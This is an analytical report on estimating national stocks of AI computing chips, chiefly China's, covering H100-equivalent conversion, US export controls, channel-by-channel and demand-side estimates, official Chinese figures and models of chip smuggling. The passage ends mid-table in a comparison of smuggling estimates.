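# Narrowing Estimates of National AI Computing Stocks Through Export Enforcement and Mandatory Reporting

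## What a national AI computing stock is and who needs to know it

A national AI computing stock is the total capacity of the working AI chips that a country's organisations own or that are located in the country. An AI chip is a processor built for training, the long computation in which a model learns from data, or for inference, which is running a trained model to answer requests. Chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales, owners seldom publish what they hold, and part of the trade is illegal, so anyone who wants to know a country's stock has to estimate it. Most of the evidence concerns China, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips there since October 2022.

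Governments that want to follow AI look at chips because the other ingredients are hard to count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can easily share data, algorithms and trained models, whereas chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain. Large-scale work also needs thousands of chips in one data centre, a building that supplies them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. In June 2025, the Colossus fleet of the AI company xAI consisted of 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s, all Nvidia chips, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

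### The H100-equivalent and its limits

Those 230,000 chips differ too much for a plain count to be meaningful, so they are usually converted into H100-equivalents, or H100e. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, gives the standard method. The number of chips of each model is multiplied by that model's peak speed, measured in dense 8-bit operations per second, and divided by the peak speed of an H100. The results are then added up. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The H100 and H200 contain the same processor, so each counts as 1. Chips from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, count as about 2.5 each. Colossus therefore comes to 150,000 + 50,000 + 75,000, or about 275,000 H100e.

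Converting chip counts to computing power matters more for whole countries. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported Epoch AI's finding that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% by computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

Besides the dense speed, Nvidia advertises a speed twice as high for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros, and some analysts use that higher figure. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), credits each H100 with 4 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second), about twice the dense figure. Comparing estimates that use different conventions introduces a twofold error on top of any real uncertainty.

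US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP): trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, that is, the number of bits that store each value. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits it runs half as fast and the product comes out the same, which is why TPP and H100e usually rank chips alike. They part where a chip gains unusually much from short numbers. Nvidia's B300 runs three times as many operations at 4 bits as at 8, so its TPP is one and a half times as high at 4 bits, a gain that H100e leaves out. Regulators have also used TPP to ration quantities. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, in the version of February 2025, allowed exporters to send a single recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year without an individual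 licence. That is the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls.)

Any single unit misleads when a chip is good at one job and poor at another, and the H20 is the standard example. Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market with low arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth, the rate at which stored values reach the processor. Arithmetic speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference, because the chip must fetch billions of stored values and does only a few simple calculations on each. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s and converts them to 224,000 H100e, or 0.15 each. It also describes the H20 as arguably better than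 an H100 at serving models. If that is right, the same chips are equivalent to at least 1.5 million H100s for inference, almost seven times the converted figure.

Better measures of computing capacity are appearing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists an index, published in November 2026, that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, compared with 2.6-fold for plain computing capacity. H100e is still the common unit, and an estimator who uses it should keep a list of the chip models included in the total.

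### On the territory, owned, or rented

A country's "compute" can mean the chips on its soil, the chips its organisations own anywhere in the world, or the capacity they rent from others. Published figures for China differ partly because they use different definitions. Epoch AI's customs-based data indicate that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. The two figures also cover different periods, and the ownership figure omits smuggled chips and any capacity Chinese companies rent abroad.

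Even within one country, who uses AI chips can differ greatly from who owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, so a table of owners would show two of the world's leading AI developers with almost none. For that reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate dataset of the computing power developers use.

A cluster in Johor, Malaysia, shows how different definitions can assign the same chips to different countries. The cluster involves the American cloud company Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and ChinaTalk counts it as computing power that China reaches remotely. If the deal follows the usual cloud arrangement, Oracle owns the chips and ByteDance pays to use them. The cluster then belongs to Malaysia's stock by territory, to the American stock by ownership and to China's capacity by rental. Adding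 up national totals built on different definitions can count it two or three times, or miss it.

Neither the location nor the ownership of AI chips is enough to show who controls them. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) gives the same warning about the wider AI supply chain. It compares where companies have their headquarters with where the work takes place, and finds that Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain while Swiss territory hosts one. Location and ownership give a government different options. With chips, for example, Malaysia can inspect a building in Johor, and Washington can put conditions on Oracle.

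### Five ways to get capacity

| Channel | What happens | On the territory? | Owned by the country's organisations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal import | A buyer orders chips that the exporting country allows | Yes | Usually |
| Domestic production | Local companies design and make chips | Yes | Usually |
| Production abroad through proxies | A company that foreign factories may not serve has another firm place the order | Once the chips or parts arrive | Usually |
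| Smuggling | Someone brings chips in against the export rules | Yes | Usually, though the owner hides it |
| Rental | Users pay for time on chips in a foreign data centre | No | No |

Some chips fit more than one category. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that much of China's current output of AI chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend line, still depends on a stockpile of dies, the bare pieces of processor silicon, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. These chips appear as domestic products in Huawei's sales but as foreign ones in TSMC's, so an estimator has to choose one category in which to count them.

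Smuggling and rental should be considered separately because the law treats them differently. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts chips as smuggled only if they physically entered China, and notes that US controls generally permit Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Companies can also substitute one for the other. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expect that tighter rules on cloud access could push companies back towards buying hardware, some of it on the grey market. A fall in either smuggling or rental is therefore weak evidence that the total has fallen.

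### US export controls from 2022 to 2025

Export controls require a seller to obtain a government licence before sending certain goods to certain buyers or countries. In October 2022 BIS restricted AI chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic performance and the speed of their connections to other chips, which stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 to China. Nvidia then introduced the A800 and H800, which were nearly as fast at arithmetic but had slower connections. A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the criteria around TPP and restricted both chips, and Nvidia introduced the H20. In January 2025 BIS issued a broader rule on the worldwide spread of advanced chips and AI models. A correction in the Federal Register (2025) confirmed that the most powerful class of chip needed a licence for every destination. The Trump administration halted H20 sales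 to China in April 2025 and announced in May that it would rescind the January rule. It later allowed limited H20 sales again, and in December 2025 it decided to allow sales of the much stronger H200 as well. BIS put that decision into a formal licensing policy in January 2026, and further US rules followed in November.

Each change in the export rules closed the Chinese market to one set of chips and opened it to another, so the legal part of China's stock was acquired in sequence, first A100s, then A800s and H800s, then H20s. An estimator who knows the dates of these changes can check whether a claimed purchase was possible.

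### Who needs the figure, and how precisely

Officials and legislators want to know the size of a national AI computing stock first of all to judge whether export controls work. A rough estimate is enough for the broadest version of that question. IFP calculated that the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 with no chip exports and no smuggling, and at most 6.7 times as much if H200 sales were unrestricted. Officials could still distinguish those situations with an estimate that was wrong by a factor of two, but they could not use it to determine whether a particular enforcement measure had cut smuggling by a third. They would need to estimate the volume smuggled through one channel before and after the measure, each time with a margin of error well under a third.

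Some rules can be applied without estimating the stock. The H200 licences of January 2026, for example, require that total shipments to China stay within 50% of equivalent shipments to American users, which can be checked from sellers' records. Tang and Tran observe that Washington has never settled whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or merely shape the conditions for it. Better estimates will not resolve this, and the same stock could count as success on one of those aims and failure on another.

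Forecasters want the figure to predict what AI another country can build, but the total is a weak guide to this. CSIS argues that the decisive question is whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to match American training runs. A country with 2 million H100e needs only 5% of them for a cluster of 100,000, so halving or doubling the estimate hardly changes the answer. The type of chip and how the chips are grouped matter more. ChinaTalk compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100e each, one with about 1.55 million mostly strong chips in a few well-connected data centres, the other with some 7 million mostly weak ones. It judges that only the first could train the next generation of leading models, because the second's chips would spend too long waiting for data from memory and from other chips. The example is extreme, but it supports the view that a forecaster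 gains more from a breakdown by chip model and by cluster than from a narrower total. The total does matter for forecasting how widely a country can deploy AI, preferably in a unit that reflects memory.

Limits on a country's computing require the most accurate estimates. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on competition with China, proposed holding China's total AI computing power to 10% of America's. If the American total were 15 million H100e, the cap would be 1.5 million. An estimate of China's total with a 90% range of 1.2 to 2.4 million would be consistent both with compliance and with exceeding the cap by 60%. ChinaTalk's range for China is wider still, with a top about 2.7 times its bottom. Moolenaar's later bill replaced the cap with a limit tied to the best chips China can make at scale, which ChinaTalk considers easier to observe. An international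 agreement limiting computing would need an even more accurate baseline, to within a few per cent, because a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would be less than 7% of a permitted 1.5 million. No outside estimate of China's stock is close to that accurate.

Other users have different needs. Lower bounds were enough for economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) comparing countries' AI computing clusters. They treated the Chinese data this way, citing limited coverage and the opacity of China's computing infrastructure. Malaysia's government needs the names of chip importers. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026 that officials could not enforce American re-export rules because they did not know who was importing the chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The country has 117 approved data centre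 projects, and the minister had asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's customers there.

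## Making a first estimate and finding where its error lies

An estimator normally counts the chips that came through each channel, converts them to H100e and adds up the results. ChinaTalk did this for China in 2026 and estimated that Chinese organisations could use about 2.8 million H100e, with about 1.8 million in China and 1.0 million abroad. Chinese companies rented most of the capacity abroad, but ChinaTalk also includes data centre projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, where the two companies may own some of the chips. For the stock on Chinese territory, the starting figure is 1.8 million.

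### Counting channel by channel

Legal purchases are the easiest part to estimate, because Nvidia and its American rival AMD publish accounts. China bought about 198,000 A100s before the controls of October 2022. An A100 has 0.315 times the peak speed of an H100, so these chips come to 62,000 H100e. The same calculation gives 38,000 for the A800, 116,000 for the H800, 224,000 for the H20 and 22,000 for two AMD models. Including the A100s, the total is about 460,000 H100e, and ChinaTalk's 90% range is 395,000 to 570,000. Most of that uncertainty concerns the A100, because Nvidia sold it worldwide and an estimator has to infer China's share, whereas Nvidia made its later models for China alone.

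Chinese companies' own chips add about 904,000 H100e. Huawei's Ascend line makes up some 701,000 of that, followed by Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head with 70,500 and Cambricon with 44,000. ChinaTalk is unsure of the chip counts and the factors for converting them to H100e, especially for Huawei. Its figures for several small makers also stop in mid-2025, earlier than the rest of the data for this channel.

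The remaining two channels depend on simulations. For smuggling, ChinaTalk adds its own estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025 to an estimate of 140,000 for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. For capacity abroad, it adds up known and suspected clusters, then scales up the total to account for undiscovered ones.

| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Width of range | Share of the total's spread |
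|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases, in China | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 175,000 | 1% |
| Domestic chips, in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 540,000 | 9% |
| Smuggled chips, in China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 1,151,500 | 43% |
| Capacity abroad, mostly rented | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 47% |

The last column treats the four errors as independent, so their variances add, and each channel's share of the total variance is roughly the square of its width divided by the sum of the four squares. Smuggling and rental together account for about 90% of the variance, though they make up only about half of the central estimate.

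The choice of channels also explains some of the disagreement between published figures. ChinaTalk's total gives China about 14% of a world stock it puts at 20 million H100e. Without smuggled and rented chips, the share falls to about 7%, not far from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese companies own just over 5%.

### Why the ranges do not add

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for the total, found by adding up the lower ends and the upper ends of the ranges for the four channels. That method is right only if all the channels err in the same direction at once. If the errors are unrelated and each channel has a 5% chance of falling below its range, the chance that all four do so together is 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. The range for the total would then contain the true value far more than 90% of the time, provided that the ranges for the separate channels are sound.

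If the errors are independent, a better way to approximate the total's range is to square the distance from each central estimate to the end of its range, add the squares and take the square root. The upward distances are 110,000, 196,000, 893,000 and 774,000, which combine to about 1.2 million. The downward distances combine to about 0.6 million. This gives a range of roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million, a little over half as wide as the one ChinaTalk published.

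This is still approximate, because some of the ranges are lopsided. A simulation handles lopsided ranges properly by drawing one value at random for each channel, adding the four, repeating this many thousands of times, and taking the 5th and 95th percentiles of the sums. ChinaTalk ran such simulations for smuggling in 2025 and for rental, but not for the total. Its combined smuggling range for 2024 and 2025 has the same fault on a smaller scale, because it adds the two years' low ends together and their high ends together.

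Independence is also an assumption, and it may be wrong. An analyst who underestimates how much illicit or discreet activity escapes notice will probably set both smuggling and rental too low. If all the errors moved together in this way, the range of 1.8 to 4.8 million would be correct. Other errors cancel out. If investigators believe that a Chinese company is renting a cluster in Malaysia when someone has moved the chips to China, the rental figure is too high and the smuggling figure too low by the same amount, so the total is unaffected. A careful estimator would build such links into the simulation and report how much the answer depends on them.

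Better evidence on smuggling and rental would narrow the estimate most. On the independent calculation, the range for the total is about 1.8 million H100e wide. Removing all the error from either smuggling or rental would narrow it to about 1.4 million, and removing the error from both would narrow it to about 0.6 million. Perfect knowledge of domestic production would narrow it by about 7%, and perfect knowledge of legal purchases by less than 1%. The stock on Chinese territory excludes rental. The estimate for that stock ranges from about 1.4 to 2.7 million H100e, and smuggling causes some 80% of the spread.

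None of the four ranges accounts for some sources of error. For example, ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burnt out. If a tenth of the chips in China had failed, the count would fall by about 180,000, which is more than the width of the range for legal purchases. ChinaTalk writes that it is confident of its number only to within an order of magnitude, which is much wider than its 90% range. The 90% range is best read as the spread that follows from the chosen inputs, and it does not allow for the possibility that those inputs are wrong.

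### The check from demand

A day after the supply-side count, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino, that started from the workloads China's chips have to run. It also came to 2.8 million H100e.

Corvino first estimated that running AI models for Chinese services would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. The largest item is business use, at 50,000. This figure is based on OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year, and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. (A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, often a short word or part of a longer one.) Together these customers used at least 290 trillion tokens, which would occupy about 41,000 H100s for a year at 0.8 million tokens per H100-hour. Corvino added a rough allowance for other American suppliers and then assumed that Chinese business demand was 40%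 of the American level. Recommendation systems for shopping and video add 30,000. Surveillance, military and industrial uses add 45,000, the figure Corvino is least confident in. Some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000.

Chips that serve users are idle at night and between requests. Corvino assumed that they are in use 55% of the time, so it takes 431,000 installed H100e to do the work of 237,000 running constantly. For training, Corvino started with the 2.8 million H800-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. Corvino raised this by half to allow for under-reporting and scaled it up to all Chinese developers, reaching 298 million H100-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% use, each H100e supplies 2,336 hours, so the country needs about 128,000 of them for training. Serving users and training together require about 558,000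 H100e.

The last step divides 558,000 by the share of the fleet at work at any moment. Corvino assumed that this share is only 20%, because chips may be in transit, in newly built clusters or in reserve. That gives a total of 2.8 million. A share of 30% gives 1.9 million, and 10% gives 5.6 million. ChinaTalk estimates that each percentage point changes the total by 186,000 H100e, but that is an average over the range from 10% to 30%. One point changes the total by about 140,000 near 20% and about 500,000 near 10%.

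The agreement between the two estimates is some reason to trust them, because the authors worked separately, used different kinds of evidence (shipments and workloads), and did not share their numbers until both had finished. But the demand estimate could have been anywhere from 1.9 to 5.6 million on assumptions that Corvino considered plausible, and nearly all of the supply-side range lies within those bounds. The 20% came from conversations and from the range that other analysts commonly propose. If any of them derived it by comparing workloads with a count of chips, the demand estimate depends partly on a supply estimate.

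The calculation also counts idle chips twice. Corvino divides 558,000 H100e by 20%, defined as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, and lists training chips idle between runs among the reasons that share is low. But the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for requests or for the next training run. The chips in use at a given moment amount to 237,000 H100e for inference plus an average of 34,000 for training (the 298 million hours spread over a year). Dividing that sum by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published result. One could defend the published result by taking 20% to mean the share of chips in active service, but then 2.2 million H100e would be in transit, starting up or in reserve, which is hard to believe of companies that complain of shortages.

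The comparison is also loose because ChinaTalk applies the 20% to chips that China has purchased, so the supply-side figure to compare it with is closer to 1.8 million than to 2.8 million. For these reasons, the demand estimate adds little to the supply-side count, though it does show that China's visible AI services do not require more chips than the count contains.

### China's official figure

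The Chinese government publishes its own total for what it calls intelligent computing power, meaning capacity for AI. Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, announced on 21 April 2026 that at the end of March it had reached 1,882 exaflops, or 1,882 billion billion operations per second (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026). The figure means little without the numerical precision of the operations (how many bits represent each number), which the report does not give.

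The ministry's own release on the first quarter labels the 1,882-exaflop figure FP16, meaning 16-bit operations. China News Service's *工信部:一季度我国数字产业收入9.5万亿元 同比增长12.9%* (2026) reproduced the text from the ministry's WeChat account, and an English summary from the World Internet Conference (2026) has the same label. An H100 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so 1,882 exaflops equals about 1.9 million H100e. Misreading the figure as 8-bit operations would halve the estimate to about 0.95 million.

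The label leaves some doubt, because the ministry does not say whether data centre operators must report dense speeds or may report the doubled speeds that Nvidia also advertises. If they all reported the doubled speeds, the true figure would again be close to 0.95 million.

The figure has grown quickly, and two authorities publish versions of it.

| End of | Industry ministry (exaflops) | Data authorities (exaflops) | Equivalent in H100e, if dense 16-bit |
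|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | – | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | – | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | – | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2,400 | 2.21 or 2.43 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | – | 2.62 million |

The ministry's first figure comes from Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025), and its June 2026 figure from Xinhua (2026). Zhou and Zhao's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026) reports the latest figure, which is 146% higher than a year earlier. For the other set of figures, Gao's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026) takes the December total from an annual National Data Administration report that also uses the FP16 label. The Internet Info Agency (2026) takes the June figure of 2,400 from a speech by Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development.

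The two versions differ by about 10% for June 2026, so joining them into one series requires care. The ministry's growth rate implies about 1,054 exaflops in September 2025. Comparing that with the data administration's December figure gives growth of 51% in three months, but part of that increase may only reflect the change in reporting authority.

The December figure is the closest in date to ChinaTalk's count. At 1.61 million H100e, it is 11% below ChinaTalk's 1.82 million for China and well inside the range of 1.4 to 2.7 million. This agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement with the demand estimate, because the authorities presumably started from data centre records. Still, an estimator should not use it to conclude first that the official figure refers to dense operations and then that the count is right.

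It also does not reduce the largest uncertainty about chips on Chinese territory, because operators may or may not report smuggled chips to the authorities. ChinaTalk's count for China is 1.36 million without smuggled chips and 1.82 million with them. The official figure of 1.61 million is close to the midpoint. It is equally consistent with a total that includes smuggled chips but misses some idle or broken ones, and with a total that omits smuggled chips but includes somewhat more domestic ones than ChinaTalk does.

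### Forecasts for 2026 and what happened

Forecasts of next year's purchases use the same channels, but they can also be wrong about what governments will decide. One forecaster, writing before the summer of 2026, expected China to acquire capacity equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s that year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. At about 2.5 H100e each, that is 800,000 H100e, with a range of 375,000 to 1.5 million. The forecaster expected legal imports of the H200 to supply 60%, or about 480,000 chips. Huawei's Ascends would supply 25%, limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need. Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through proxies would supply the rest. The forecast left out rental.

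Washington opened the way for H200 sales to China in January, but Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, did not disclose until mid-July that deliveries had begun, in very limited quantities, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026). At the end of August, Nvidia still forecast no data centre revenue from China, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). It then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, so even the seller had the wrong figure two months before the quarter ended. In November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping these chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

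Nvidia did not give the number of chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys about 80,000 H200s, a sixth of what the forecaster expected for the year. That fits AsiaOne's report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 more H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing, which wants to rely less on American technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports into the mainland. The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because the chips would be worth $18 billion at the same assumed price. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of them as sold, or the figure may be too high.

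Whether these chips belong in China's stock depends on how the stock is defined. They were not working on the mainland, but Chinese companies may already own some of them. If Beijing lets them in, they will add a third to ChinaTalk's count for China. The forecast is just as sensitive to these chips. If the other channels supplied what the forecaster expected, China's acquisitions come to about 400,000 H100e without the chips in Hong Kong, near the bottom of the range, and about 1 million with them, comfortably above the central forecast. Beijing's decision on whether to admit the chips therefore affects the estimate more than any error in counting Ascends.

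ChinaTalk's demand-side article also estimated that China would need about 5, 11 or 22 million H100e by the end of 2026 if the work of running models grew twofold, fivefold or tenfold. It considered the highest figure unlikely. These scenarios assume the share of chips in use stays at 20%. If the other 80% really were idle, companies could meet much of the new demand by using those chips. The ministry's figure rose by 38% between March and September. At that pace it would nearly double in a year, which supports only the lowest scenario.

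The ministry's figure still rose by 710 exaflops in those six months, or about 720,000 H100e. That is almost as much as the forecaster expected companies to buy in the entire year, and few H200s were entering the mainland at the time. Domestic factories or smugglers may have supplied more than expected, or the ministry may have begun to include data centres that it had previously missed. Timing could also explain part of the rise, because a chip that a company bought in 2025 and switched on in 2026 counts as a 2025 purchase but adds to the official figure in 2026.

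## Estimating how many chips were smuggled

Smuggling causes most of the uncertainty about the computing stock on Chinese territory, and the people who know the volumes hide them. Estimators have to start from the known cases and judge how much more smuggling went undetected. The most detailed estimate, made by Epoch AI in April 2026, has a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smugglers would have supplied more than half of China's AI computing power.

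A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, usually through a dealer. Epoch AI estimated the volume at both stages, mostly from indictments and investigative journalism. Its estimate of chips diverted from the legal supply chain has a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its estimate of chips resold on the grey market inside China has a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Both describe the same chips, so in theory they should agree.

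### The alleged cases

The diversion estimate starts from a database of 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of that computing power. In the larger one, employees of the American manufacturer Super Micro allegedly diverted servers totalling 141,000 H100e. In the other, chips totalling 111,000 H100e were reported missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies smuggling. The remaining ten cases range from a college student's six A100s to 10,000 chips.

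The true total could be lower than 282,000, because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some diverted chips may have ended up outside China. It could also be higher, because the database contains only cases that became public. Epoch AI left out attempts known to have failed.

To allow for doubtful allegations, Epoch AI applied a general discount, assuming that about 80% of what is alleged is accurate (90% range 61% to 94%). It also set limits for individual cases. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth of servers to China but allege that most of the $2.5 billion worth went there, so Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of it did. For Megaspeed, where the evidence came from journalists rather than an indictment, it used a range from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips.

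### From known cases to a total

The remaining step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of diverted chips that an investigation, prosecution or news report has brought to light:

total smuggled = alleged total × share of the allegations that is true ÷ detection rate

The general discount alone (× 0.8) reduces the alleged total from 282,000 to about 226,000 H100e. The middle column below divides that figure by several detection rates. The last column also uses the midpoint of Epoch AI's limits for the two large cases, which reduces Super Micro to 106,000 H100e and Megaspeed to 55,000. This lowers the alleged total to 191,000, or 153,000 after the general discount.

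| Detection rate | Total with the general discount only (H100e) | Total with case-by-case discounts too (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 0.90 million | 0.61 million |
| 60% | 0.38 million | 0.26 million |
| 80% | 0.28 million | 0.19 million |

At a 25% detection rate, the simple calculation gives 0.9 million, while Epoch AI's published median is 530,000. The case-by-case discounts explain most of this gap because they apply to the two cases that dominate the database.

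Epoch AI's main text gives the detection rate a 90% range of 10% to 80% and a median of 25%, but a footnote gives a range of 10% to 60% and a median of 24.5%. The published results fit the wider range better. If the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, the median is the square root of the product of the range's two ends, which is about 28% for the wider range and 24.5% for the footnote's. Dividing 153,000 by 28% gives about 540,000, close to the published median, while dividing by 24.5% gives about 625,000. The choice of range most affects the low end of the estimate, where a rate of 80% implies a quarter fewer smuggled chips than a rate of 60%.

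There is little evidence for either range. Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), which it considered more comparable to chip smuggling than the drug trade because they also involve financial deception. But tax authorities can estimate how much evasion they normally miss by auditing a random sample of returns, and nobody has drawn a random sample of exported AI chips. On a logarithmic scale, uncertainty about the detection rate accounts for about 85% of the variance in the diversion estimate, and uncertainty about the allegations accounts for the rest. If new evidence showed that the detection rate was between 20% and 40%, the top of the diversion range would be about three times the bottom instead of nine times.

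Using a single detection rate for all cases is also a strong simplification. Investigators are more likely to notice a scheme worth $2.5 billion than a sale of 60 chips. Suppose they detect half of the volume in very large schemes and a tenth in smaller ones. The two large cases, discounted to 129,000 H100e, then imply 258,000 for schemes of that size. The ten small cases, discounted to 24,000, imply another 240,000. The total is about 500,000, near the published median, but almost half of it now comes from small dealers, which would call for a different kind of enforcement.

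### Counting the sellers

Epoch AI took most of the structure of its resale estimate from Grunewald and Fist (2025). Their Center for a New American Security report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, is also the source of ChinaTalk's figure for 2024. Grunewald and Fist estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90% range of roughly 17,000 to 770,000.

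Grunewald and Fist modeled two smuggling routes. In the first, dealers buy modest numbers of chips through shell companies in other countries. Wall Street Journal reporters had counted about 70 distributors openly advertising restricted chips, and Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own search of Chinese marketplaces. They allowed for half or double that number, 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In the second route, smugglers set up real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia as fronts. They assumed that one to ten such companies each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40% to 99% of them to China. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that dealers were the only major route, a 20% chance that both routes operated, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

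The dealer-based estimate can be reproduced by hand. The geometric mean of 38 and 150 is about 75 dealers, and the geometric mean of 204 and 12,000 is about 1,560 chips per dealer per year. Multiplying the two gives about 118,000 chips, not far from the published median. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Sales per dealer contribute far more to this spread than the number of dealers, because the highest sales figure is 59 times the lowest.

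News reports suggested an average of only about 200 chips per seller per year, which would imply 15,000 chips in all. Grunewald and Fist used much higher volumes because reporters had also described single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and because the press may have missed larger operations. Their estimate therefore depends on a judgement about how many large dealers there are. As a check, they searched online listings and found 57 for servers and 75 for separate chips. Among sellers who gave their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for the server listings and 400 for the separate chips. That implies a total stock of nearly 100,000 chips, though they warn that some listings are probably fake and that the largest sales are unlikely to appear online.

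Epoch AI kept these inputs for 2024 and widened the range of sellers to between 20 and 200 for 2025. For the months in 2025 when the United States restricted the H20, it also allowed for much larger dealers, after the Financial Times reported that one called Gate of the Era had handled almost $400 million of chips. It then scaled up the result because some users bypass dealers, with a median assumption that dealers handle 82% of smuggled chips. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise, and reporters can find them more easily than a company's private scheme.

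The width of this estimate depends strongly on whether sellers' volumes are assumed to vary independently or together. If each seller's volume is an independent random draw, high and low draws cancel out across 75 sellers and the total looks far too certain. If all sellers share one average, nothing cancels out and the range becomes implausibly wide. Epoch AI combined the two approaches, using a market-wide factor that moves all sellers together and letting each seller also vary individually.

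### Combining the two estimates

To combine the estimates, Epoch AI repeatedly drew a random value from each and averaged the pair, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The median of these averages is 660,000 H100e, which is higher than a weighted average of the two medians (below 615,000) because both estimates have a long tail of high values, and a very high draw raises an average by more than a low draw reduces it.

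Averaging also narrows the range, because an extreme draw from one estimate is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other. This narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. The estimates share some evidence, since five of the 12 cases are used in both, and the $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times traced in China in mid-2025 may include some of the Super Micro servers. Their main unknowns differ, because one estimate depends on the detection rate and the other on how much each dealer sells. But if the errors always moved together, the combined range would be about 0.2 to 1.9 million H100e, compared with the published 0.29 to 1.6 million.

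Epoch AI considers it almost certain that more than 300,000 H100e were smuggled, because public allegations already add up to nearly that much and most smuggling probably goes undetected. The separate estimates support this lower limit less strongly. If each is lognormally distributed, the diversion estimate leaves about a one in five chance that the total is lower, and the resale estimate about one in nine.

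### Three estimates with shared inputs

The published estimates look reassuringly close.

| Estimate | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Both years (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
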